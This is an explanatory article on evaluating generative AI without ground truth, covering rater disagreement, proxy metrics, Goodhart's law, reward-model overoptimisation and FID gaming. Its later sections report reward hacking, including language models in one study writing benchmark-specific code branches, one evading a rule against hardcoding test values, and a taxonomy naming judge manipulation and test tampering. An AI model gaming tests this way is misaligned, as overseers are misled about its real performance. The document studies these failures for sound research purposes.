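# Evaluating generated outputs without ground truth, and how metrics are gamed

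## Judging an output when there is no answer key

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new material, such as text, images, computer code, molecular designs or drafts of research ideas. To compare or improve these systems, evaluators need to tell good outputs from bad. In arithmetic or multiple-choice tests, they can check each output against a ground truth, which is a trusted correct answer or set of correct answers. Poems, pictures and market analyses have no ground truth, so evaluators estimate quality using statistics over many outputs, automatic scores, judgments by other models, or people's opinions. Any of these measures can improve while the outputs get no better. This is called metric gaming, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

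Which of two summaries is better can depend on what the reader wants to know. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to summarize a news story about the former baseball player Reggie Jackson, who tried to sell the 13 letters of the old Yankee Stadium sign at Sotheby's and found no buyer. One annotator, who also had three questions to answer, wrote that the auction "failed to produce any bids" and gave the years the letters had lit the stadium. Another, who was free to choose what mattered, wrote that nobody except an employee had bid and that Jackson was surprised. The story supports both accounts of the bidding, because a Sotheby's employee offered $260,000 to get it started but, according to a caption, the letters received no bids.

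The annotators did not share an unstated answer either. They also marked the sentences they had relied on in 100 stories, which averaged 16.6 sentences each. When they were free to choose, at least three of the five agreed on an average of only 0.627 sentences per story.

An evaluator could still pick one human summary as the reference and score the rest by resemblance. ROUGE, a family of metrics long standard in summarisation, counts shared words. One variant, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. *References Matter* (2025) used ROUGE-L to score each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document, and the averages for three datasets were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. Swapping one reference for another also changed which systems ranked highest, though metrics that compare meaning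 gave steadier rankings. When three graduate students rated summaries without knowing who had written them, they often rated the model-written ones above the human ones, so scoring by resemblance to a human reference may even favour the worse summary.

Longer outputs differ in substance as well as wording. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One estimates total demand and how much that estimate depends on income assumptions. The other divides older people into groups, such as those living alone who may need home care and active retirees who may spend on travel. Both can satisfy the request. Scoring them separately does not show which contributes more, and an evaluator can prefer one without knowing whether either is adequate.

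### Four ways to lack an answer

Often a task has many good answers, and no further research would show which one is correct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 37,426 real chatbot queries, and it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer. "Write a metaphor about time" is open-ended, as a request for a picture of a harbour at dusk would be. The researchers collected 25 human judgements on each pair of responses they tested, and the annotators often disagreed.

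An open research question has a correct answer that nobody knows. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), on research-level mathematics, represents the missing answer key as an oracle O(Q, C), which returns 1 if the candidate solution C to question Q is fully correct and 0 otherwise. One substitute is majority voting, which generates many solutions and keeps the most common final answer. This works when solutions end in a number or a yes or no, but not when they are proof sketches, which have no final answer to count. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark built from unsolved questions, uses "validators" that only try to rule out false answers and leave the rest to human reviewers. *UQ* measures how good these validators are on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions with known answers. This test is informative only to the extent that errors on solved questions resemble errors on unsolved ones, which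 nobody can check directly.

Some answers can be found, but finding them takes too long. A research report written by an AI agent may contain hundreds of claims, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that verifying a single one can take hours. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. When they instead audited evidence gathered by verification agents, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds. The length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief response can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to assess. Even a summary can take a long time to check. In *LongEval*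 (2023), a study of long-document summaries, nearly all the annotators thought they had to read the whole source before judging whether a summary was faithful to it.

Finally, competent judges may disagree about what is good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 means full agreement and values near 0 mean the scores have almost nothing in common. Disagreement was sharpest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of good care. One put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and another the person's culture. The average of their scores represents none of these views. A study of three raters cannot show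 how common such disagreement is, but it does show that it can persist despite training and a shared rubric. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses the term "reasonable pluralism" for expert disagreement that no clearer definition would remove, and refers such cases to a larger group of experts, whose decision is still a judgment rather than a fact.

The distinctions matter when someone has to decide how to spend money. Extra hours of checking will improve the verdict on a technical report but do little to improve the psychiatrists' verdicts. Real tasks also mix the four. For example, a medical review can contain hundreds of checkable claims and end in a recommendation that good doctors disagree about.

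### What evaluators want and what they measure

Suppose a company wants its model to write accurate, useful summaries. Accuracy and usefulness are the target quality, meaning what the evaluator cares about. The company cannot measure usefulness directly, so it computes a proxy, such as ROUGE, which is a measurable score used in place of the target. A reference-free metric is a proxy that needs no reference answer, only the output and usually its prompt or source. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes one family of these metrics, in which a question-answering program answers the same questions using first the source text and then the summary, and the metric compares the two sets of answers.

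Two kinds of proxy are themselves models. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare outputs. A reward model learns from human preferences, usually choices between two outputs, to predict which outputs people would prefer. Developers can then score outputs during training without asking anyone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the generating model to produce outputs that score well on the reward model.

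To interpret a reported score, readers need to know whether the metric helped shape the outputs. A metric is an optimised signal if developers used it to train the model, filter its data, choose among saved versions or pick the best of several samples. It is a held-out metric if they only logged and reported it. Ito and colleagues list re-ranking, data filtering and reward among the established uses of reference-free metrics, so the same metric can be held out in one experiment and optimised in another.

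Goodhart's law explains why the difference matters: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it this way in 1997, but the idea goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) connects the law with the common mistake of confusing a metric with the criterion behind it. Practitioners who do this can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion. The law is an adage and doesn't specify how fast a measure decays; working that out requires a mathematical model of the particular proxy and the pressure on it.

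### Agreement on the wrong thing

If five raters grade ten summaries for accuracy without seeing the source documents, they might all reward the summaries that read smoothly and cite exact figures, and so agree almost perfectly. Their scores would measure how accurate each summary looks. Such scores are reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result, but they are not valid, because they don't measure what their users think they measure.

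Capable judge models can all make the same mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to count the falsehoods asserted by agents in a multi-agent system. The scoring rule counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalised agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under that rule. Because how often agents reported errors varied with the condition being tested, the error biased the comparison, and a larger sample would not have removed the bias.

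In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model rate 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI five times, scoring how much concern each expressed on scales from 0 to 5. The runs agreed almost exactly, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996. But the ratings correlated only weakly with the same stakeholders' survey answers about their concerns, at 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. The survey isn't ground truth either. Business associations voiced more worry in public than in the survey, and the ratings may well be a fair measure of public rhetoric, though they are a poor measure of what the stakeholders reported in the survey.

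High agreement reassures people partly because it is easy to obtain. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that high agreement may reflect shared biases, and that reliability is much easier to measure than validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that language models tend to agree with one another more than people do on contested questions, such as what counts as hate speech, and that using them as annotators can hide human disagreement worth knowing about.

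One can test for the missing property directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edit an item x with an edit T and compare the judge's verdicts J before and after:

- S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], over edits that should leave the verdict alone, such as a change of formatting
- R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], over edits that should change it, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins"

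A judge that always returns the same verdict gets a perfect score for stability (S) but a zero for responding to changes that matter (R). Human annotators decided which edits should matter. Seven judge models, compared at similar levels of stability, scored S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. They held steady when they should have but missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered, a problem that measuring stability alone would not have revealed. The items tested whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, so the figures may not hold for other criteria.

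### Evaluation as social-science measurement

Social scientists have long measured concepts that nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy, ideology and media bias. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators of generative AI face the same task and should borrow social scientists' method. Its framework, adapted from one by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels. Evaluators start with a background concept and all its competing meanings, narrow it to an explicit definition (the "systematized concept"), build instruments from that definition, and then take measurements. In a last step, interrogation, they test the instruments and results before anyone relies on them.

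One worked example is measuring text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, then defines the concept through observable patterns, such as language that equates a group with an animal or a disease. The counts of each pattern are added to measure the extent of demeaning text in an output. The evaluator chooses annotators and writes their guidelines only after these steps. Because the definition is separate from the measuring instrument, people who can't audit a classifier can still object to the definition. In practice, one objection was that the patterns omitted the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

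Interrogation draws on seven kinds of evidence. The definition and the instrument should look reasonable (face validity) and cover the concept (content validity). The results should agree with other validated measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and differ from measures of something else, such as mere hostility (discriminant validity). They should also match what people already know, for instance that demeaning text draws complaints (hypothesis validity), and predict related facts (predictive validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the numbers, for example when a filter silences the groups it was meant to protect. The consultation ratings that Batzdorfer and Santagiustina collected failed a test of convergent validity.

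The auction story shows that defining a concept can increase agreement about it. When Kryściński and colleagues gave annotators three questions that each summary had to answer, the number of sentences that at least three annotators thought important more than doubled, from 0.627 to 1.392 per story. The higher agreement doesn't establish that those questions were the right way to define importance.

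Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loosely defined concept to a benchmark. They argue that testing instruments against labelled data, as some researchers already do, covers only one narrow form of validity, and that the labels need validating too. They also concede that nobody knows definitively how much validity is enough. Their framework can show that the psychiatrists disagree about the definition of good care, but it cannot determine which definition to use. These worries are not new. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted their complaints into 22 recurring concerns, including the validity of metrics and of supposedly gold-standard labels.

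### The substitutes in brief

Statistics over sets compare a batch of outputs with a batch of real examples, such as ten thousand generated faces with ten thousand photographs. They can show that a model's faces are too similar to one another, but they can't assess any single face. Learned scores can rate a single output. They come from reward models, judge models or models fitted to human ratings, and they take little enough compute to run on every output, so it is tempting to optimise for them.

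Human judgement is slower, and its results depend on whether raters score outputs one at a time or choose between two. Wu and colleagues built an automatic evaluator that does both, checking each report against fixed requirements and comparing pairs on reasoning and synthesis. It matched 69 of 80 human preferences, though this agreement is only as informative as those preferences are reliable.

A partial check can settle a narrow question, such as whether a program runs or whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, but it doesn't measure overall quality. For example, Huang and colleagues observe that a citation check skips every claim without a citation and passes a claim whose source is outdated or disputed.

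## Why a score stops measuring quality once it is optimised

In the simplest mathematical model of Goodhart's law, the score is s = q + e, where q is an output's quality and e is the error in scoring it. Suppose that q and e are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores 3 may be excellent, or it may be mediocre with a large error in its favour. Because q and e have the same distribution, each contributes 1.5 to that score on average. For any score s, the expected quality is s/2.

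Best-of-N selection with N = 100 means generating 100 outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. The variance of s is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Only about 1.8 of that is quality. The scorer's errors average zero across all outputs, so it is unbiased, but the winner's error is positive on average because selecting the highest score favours outputs with positive errors. Scoring the winner again with a fresh, independent error would give about 1.8 on average.

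The split between quality and error depends on their variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and error are both normal with mean 0, the expected quality at score s is s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)). With a quality variance of 1, if the error variance were 3 instead of 1, expected quality would be only a quarter of the winning score.

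More selection still helps in this model. The best of 10,000 outputs scores about 5.4 and has a quality of about 2.7. The gap between score and quality keeps widening, but quality never falls. If quality falls as optimisation gets stronger, the cause must be something other than independent normal error.

### When large errors are too common

Suppose instead that a bug in the scoring program adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points to one output in a thousand, regardless of quality. With ten outputs, the chance that any gets a bonus is only 1%, so selection works as before. With 10,000 outputs, about ten get a bonus, and the winner is almost always the one with the largest bonus. Its expected quality is barely better than that of an output picked at random.

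Heavy-tailed errors have this effect even without a bug. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. With such errors, a huge score is more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality plus a moderate error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of these outputs returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

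In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalent result for best-of-N selection when quality has a maximum. If the score's errors are normally distributed, quality approaches that maximum as N grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a fatter tail, quality levels off above the average. With heavier tails still, such as those of Student's t distribution, quality falls back to the average.

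Even normal errors can do harm if their size depends on quality. When bad outputs get more erratic scores than good ones, the very highest scores can come mostly from bad outputs, and selection ends up worse than choosing at random. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study this as a contest between right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation. With few samples the higher average decides the contest, and with many the larger spread does. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

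N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the turning point N* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2 instead, N* is about 270,000. Because a small change in the spread can move N* a thousandfold, a test at N = 16 is weak evidence about what will happen at N = 1,000.

It isn't clear how often real reward models fail this way. Yano and colleagues used data with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model, in mathematics and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. Gui and colleagues found fewer signs of failure. They examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, and in only six was the top eighth of responses by score less accurate than average. All six were on a code-writing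 benchmark. With one of those reward models, Starling-7B, taking the best-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. But these pools held only 32 responses per prompt, so accuracy might still decline with larger pools.

### The gold reward model experiment

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation, in which optimising a proxy further stops improving the target quality or makes it worse. They had not measured it carefully, because measuring quality at each stage of optimisation requires many human judgements. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated this model as the "gold" standard and had it pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3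 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model only to check the results, which made the gold score a held-out metric.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored the correct answer, "A sponge", highest. Of 100, it scored a muddled description of a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts don't follow a smooth trend, though. Of 30,000 responses, the proxy scored one about potholes highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge". The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the experiment could not measure how far the two differ.

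To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far the optimised model had moved from the starting one. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the optimised model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all outputs, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If the optimised model always gives one answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

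Best-of-N selection has a simple formula. Rank the starting model's outputs by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of N has probability density N × u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. Putting these two distributions into the definition gives

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 100 this is 3.6 nats, and for N = 60,000 it is about 10. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so going from 3.6 to 10 nats takes 600 times as many samples. Strictly, the formula is an upper bound, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) explains, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the true divergence levels off well below it. For a model with four equally likely answers, for instance, the divergence can never exceed log 4, or 1.4 nats.

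Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to R, the gain in gold score over the starting model:

- Best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and they can change with the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero gain at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

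Gao and colleagues attribute α to the ordinary loss from random error, as in the s/2 calculation, and β mostly to outputs drifting away from the examples the proxy learned from, where its scores are less reliable. Larger proxies had smaller β. Larger language models started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation, but they overoptimised at almost the same divergence as smaller ones.

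KL divergence does not allow a fair comparison between methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N selection for the same gain, partly because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score. Developers often reduce the reward in proportion to the divergence, to keep the model close to its starting point. In these runs, this penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and acted like stopping training early, although this may depend on the training settings.

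### What later work confirmed and revised

Quality also rises and then falls under direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference comparisons without first building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. The study measured quality by GPT-4's choices between outputs, so its "gold" standard was again a model.

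*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Gui and colleagues generalise this result by showing that the best-of-N quality curve has no more turning points than the curve of expected quality against score rank. If the score-rank curve has a single peak, an evaluator with trusted labels can stop at the first N where quality no longer improves.

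Kwa and colleagues show why a KL penalty may fail altogether. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can put a tiny probability on outputs with extremely high scores. A 1-in-1,000 chance of scoring a million adds 1,000 to the average, yet the model's behaviour hardly changes. They prove that the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero, and quality need not improve. Best-of-N selection is less exposed, because it can only choose among outputs that the starting model produced. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails, the proxy score under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N, though this does not guarantee quality. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That makes the extreme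 case less likely for those models, but ordinary overoptimisation can still occur without heavy tails if the proxy's errors depend on quality.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not find a clean law for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so more optimisation stops helping once K exceeds about log M.

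The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion. The experimental fit was very good (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but a plain logarithm did almost as well at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse and can be ruled out. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

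### Selection without training

The best-of-100 calculation involved no training, and it applies equally to choosing among 100 saved versions of a model or 100 prompts. A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best score is also optimising that score, though less obviously than one who trains an image generator on an image metric or a language model on a judge's verdicts.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models write GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, the model revised the current best program, and the search kept the revision only if it scored higher on a few test settings. Gallego did not change the models' weights or prompt the models to game the score. After the search, Gallego ran each winning program on a setting the search had not used, such as a new problem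 size.

The searches produced 53 wins, meaning programs at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. Sixteen (30%) failed to transfer to the new setting, where they were less than 5% faster or gave wrong results. Nine of the sixteen were tuned to the measured settings. One of these had a special branch for when a parameter d was 2, as it was in every measured setting. The branch made it 8.14 times as fast as the original, but with d = 3 it ran at 0.90 times the original speed. Two more gave wrong results on the new setting, and three used strategies that suited only the measured data.

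The last two were real improvements whose gains didn't appear because the hardware was already at its limit, so 30% overstates the gaming. But the rate also misses some gaming, because four winners that counted as successes contained branches for the supposedly unseen setting, which the task descriptions had disclosed by mistake. The rate is only a rough estimate, since it comes from one chip and one search per task and model.

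Gallego also bounds how far a search can inflate a score by chance. Let N now stand for the number of test instances, which the evaluator draws at random, and k for the number of bits of feedback that the search receives. A search that learns only whether each revision beat the current best gets one bit per round. Ten bits allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories, and the history determines what the search tries next. Every program it could possibly try is therefore on a list of at most 2^(k+1), which exists before anyone draws the test instances. For each program on the list, the chance that its test average exceeds its true average by a given amount shrinks exponentially with N. Adding up those chances over the whole list shows that, with 95% confidence, the inflation is at most

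B × √[((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N]

where B is the range of possible scores. For large k this is of order √(k/N). With ten rounds and three test settings the bound is 1.33B, which is wider than the whole range and so guarantees nothing. Limiting inflation to a tenth of the range would take about 530 instances, or about 67,000 with the detailed speed measurements that the search actually returned.

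The rate is about as good as any such bound can be. A program that can recognise two equally common types of instance can do better on one and equally worse on the other, which leaves its true average unchanged. But a random test set usually contains more of one type, and a single comparison is enough to find out which. By repeating this over many pairs of types, a search can raise its measured score at the rate √(k/N) without any real improvement.

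A larger test set therefore reduces this kind of inflation, but only by bringing the measured average closer to the metric's true average, which does not make an invalid metric valid.

### Which errors more data can cure

Random error is the easiest to reduce. If the evaluator averages independent scores from four people for each output, the error variance in the opening example falls from 1 to 0.25. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs then scores about 2.8, of which 2.2 is quality. Running the same reward model four times doesn't reduce its error, because it normally gives the same output the same score. Its errors come partly from chance in which comparisons were in its training sample. Training on more comparisons reduces those errors, at the slow rate that Aouad and colleagues found.

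Optimisation can exploit a reward model's errors when they follow a pattern. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the model may give credit for length itself, and optimisation will then lengthen answers past the point where it helps. More comparisons of the same kind would repeat the pattern. Comparisons that include the overlong answers are more useful, but those answers may not exist until optimisation has produced them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting such data during training, assuming that α and β stay the same throughout. Splitting reinforcement learning into k equal stages, with a new proxy trained before each one, raises the final gold score by βd log k but does not remove the loss from random error.

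Retraining a whole reward model at every step takes too much compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update only a small part of it during training, using the language model's internal activity. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%, though a judge model decided the wins. New labels don't correct a reward model's error if the people providing them share it. If they also favour length for its own sake, more labels teach the reward model to match that preference more exactly.

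Deliberate cheating means acting on knowledge of the evaluation instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits into four levels: surface features such as length, shortcuts such as invented reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with the tests or tools themselves. A model can exploit length without intending to, but a model that rewrites its own tests is no longer doing the task.

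Between these extremes, results alone don't reveal intent. In Gallego's study, the model that wrote the special branch for d = 2 described it as "the benchmark case". Another winner ran at 0.34 times the original speed on its unseen setting, but over ten rounds the model never mentioned that setting in its reasoning.

Extra labels don't stop a model from editing the tests or looking up the answers if it has the access to do so. Instructions may not stop it either. One of Gallego's tasks forbade writing the test's values into the program as constants, so the model's program read the value at run time and branched on it. Hiding the test settings worked better. When Gallego removed the accidental disclosures of those settings and reran the affected searches, the four branches written for them disappeared, and one winning program's speed on the unseen setting fell from 2.31 times the original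 to 0.68.

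## Scores that compare sets of outputs with real data

Even if an evaluator can't judge whether a single generated photograph is good, they can measure how closely a set of 50,000 resembles real photographs. The usual measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. Most researchers take a lower FID to mean a better generator. Researchers have long kept the designs and settings that lowered FID, so they were already optimising for it before 2026, when they found a practical way to train generators on it directly.

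### From images to one number

To compute FID, an evaluator passes all the real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image-classification network whose weights stay fixed. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. For each set of images, the evaluator computes the mean of every feature and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The last step treats each set as a multivariate normal distribution and computes the distance between the two:

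FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance for the real images, μ_g and Σ_g are those for the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. If the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, then FID is 2² + 1² = 5. These generated images vary too little. A standard deviation of 4 would mean that they vary too much, but FID would still be 5.

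Even two sets of real images have an FID above zero, because their means and covariances differ by chance. FID is a distance and can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction raise it. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so these differences add up unless the sample is large. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared sets of real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000.

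FID's bias depends on the number of generated images, so researchers commonly generate 50,000. According to earlier work reviewed in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026), the bias also depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. Resizing the same images with different software can also change FID by several points.

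### Which real images?

The choice of real images can determine whether a change to a generator looks like progress. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) had the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 refine each picture over 15 to 50 steps. More steps generally improved the pictures according to ImageReward, a reward model for images. FID also improved when the reference images were faces, but it got worse when they came from COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet, which contain varied scenes and objects.

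Lee and Kim found that the extra steps shifted the average features in a similar direction in every comparison, towards the face datasets and away from the varied ones. In the one-feature example, moving the generated mean from 12 to 13 raises FID by 5 if the real mean is 10, but lowers it by 5 if the real mean is 15. Lee and Pak link the difference between datasets to how tightly the reference images cluster in feature space, which statistically explains 71% of the variation. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one generator and six datasets.

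Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately, while FID combines them. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. They need to be read together. Chen varied a setting called guidance, which makes each image fit its label more closely but reduces variety. At the strongest setting, precision was as high as 0.89 while recall fell to 0.025, so the images looked plausible but covered almost none of the range of real images. Higher precision is also not always better. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), real images had a precision of 0.75, lower than that of every generator in the comparison.

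### Training on FID

The same paper made FID a training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This had been difficult because a training step typically uses a thousand images or fewer, far too few to estimate FID. When Yang and colleagues trained with FID computed from 1,024 images at a time, the generator's FID got worse. They instead kept running averages of the features' means and covariances over many recent steps. Each step computes FID from these averages but adjusts the generator only through the current images.

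Further training cut the FID of pMF-B, a small generator that produces each image in a single pass, from 3.31 to 0.81. FID on this benchmark measures the distance to ImageNet's training images, and real photographs from ImageNet's separate validation set score 1.68. The generated images therefore scored better than the real photographs, although people could still clearly tell them apart. The training had moved the statistics of the generated images closer to those of the training images, whereas the validation photographs are just another sample of real pictures.

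To see what FID missed, the researchers repeated the calculation with six networks trained in different ways, including Inception. For each network, they divided the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation images' distance from it, so that real images score 1. The six-space ratio is the average of the six results. Training pMF-B on FID lowered its Inception ratio to 0.48, but its ratio was still 21 with CLIP and 26 with SigLIP, two of the other networks.

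JiT-B, a generator that normally builds each image over 50 steps, did worse. Training it to work in one step by minimising FID cut its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its six-space ratio from 15.65 to 22.48.

| Images | Networks in the training loss | FID | Six-space ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | – | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-B | none (before this training) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| pMF-B | Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
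| pMF-B | Inception, SigLIP, MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| JiT-B | none (before this training) | 3.71 | 15.65 |
| JiT-B | Inception | 0.76 | 22.48 |
| JiT-B | Inception, SigLIP, MAE | 1.00 | 5.53 |

Some of JiT-B's decline may come from the harder task of replacing 50 steps with one. Training on Inception alone worsened the six-space ratio for all three sizes of JiT but improved it for all six generators that already worked in one step.

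FID can also get worse while images improve. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on SigLIP alone, its FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71, but its CLIP ratio, a held-out metric in that run, fell from 23.30 to 10.84. They judged the objects in these images to be better structured than those from the version with an FID of 0.81. But CLIP and SigLIP both learn from image-text pairs, so CLIP isn't a fully independent check.

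### What people preferred

Training generators to optimise these distances made their images look more realistic to people. Yang and colleagues showed 17 people pairs of nine-image grids, without naming the models, and collected 2,929 votes on which grid looked more realistic. In all three families of generators, voters preferred the images made after this training to those made before it.

These generators had trained on three networks, so the votes provide little evidence about training on FID alone. The researchers thought the pMF-B with an FID of 0.81 looked better than the original, though not necessarily better than other generators with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5. The voters' favourite generator, a larger model called pMF-H, still lost to real photographs, although its FID of 0.77 was less than half theirs.

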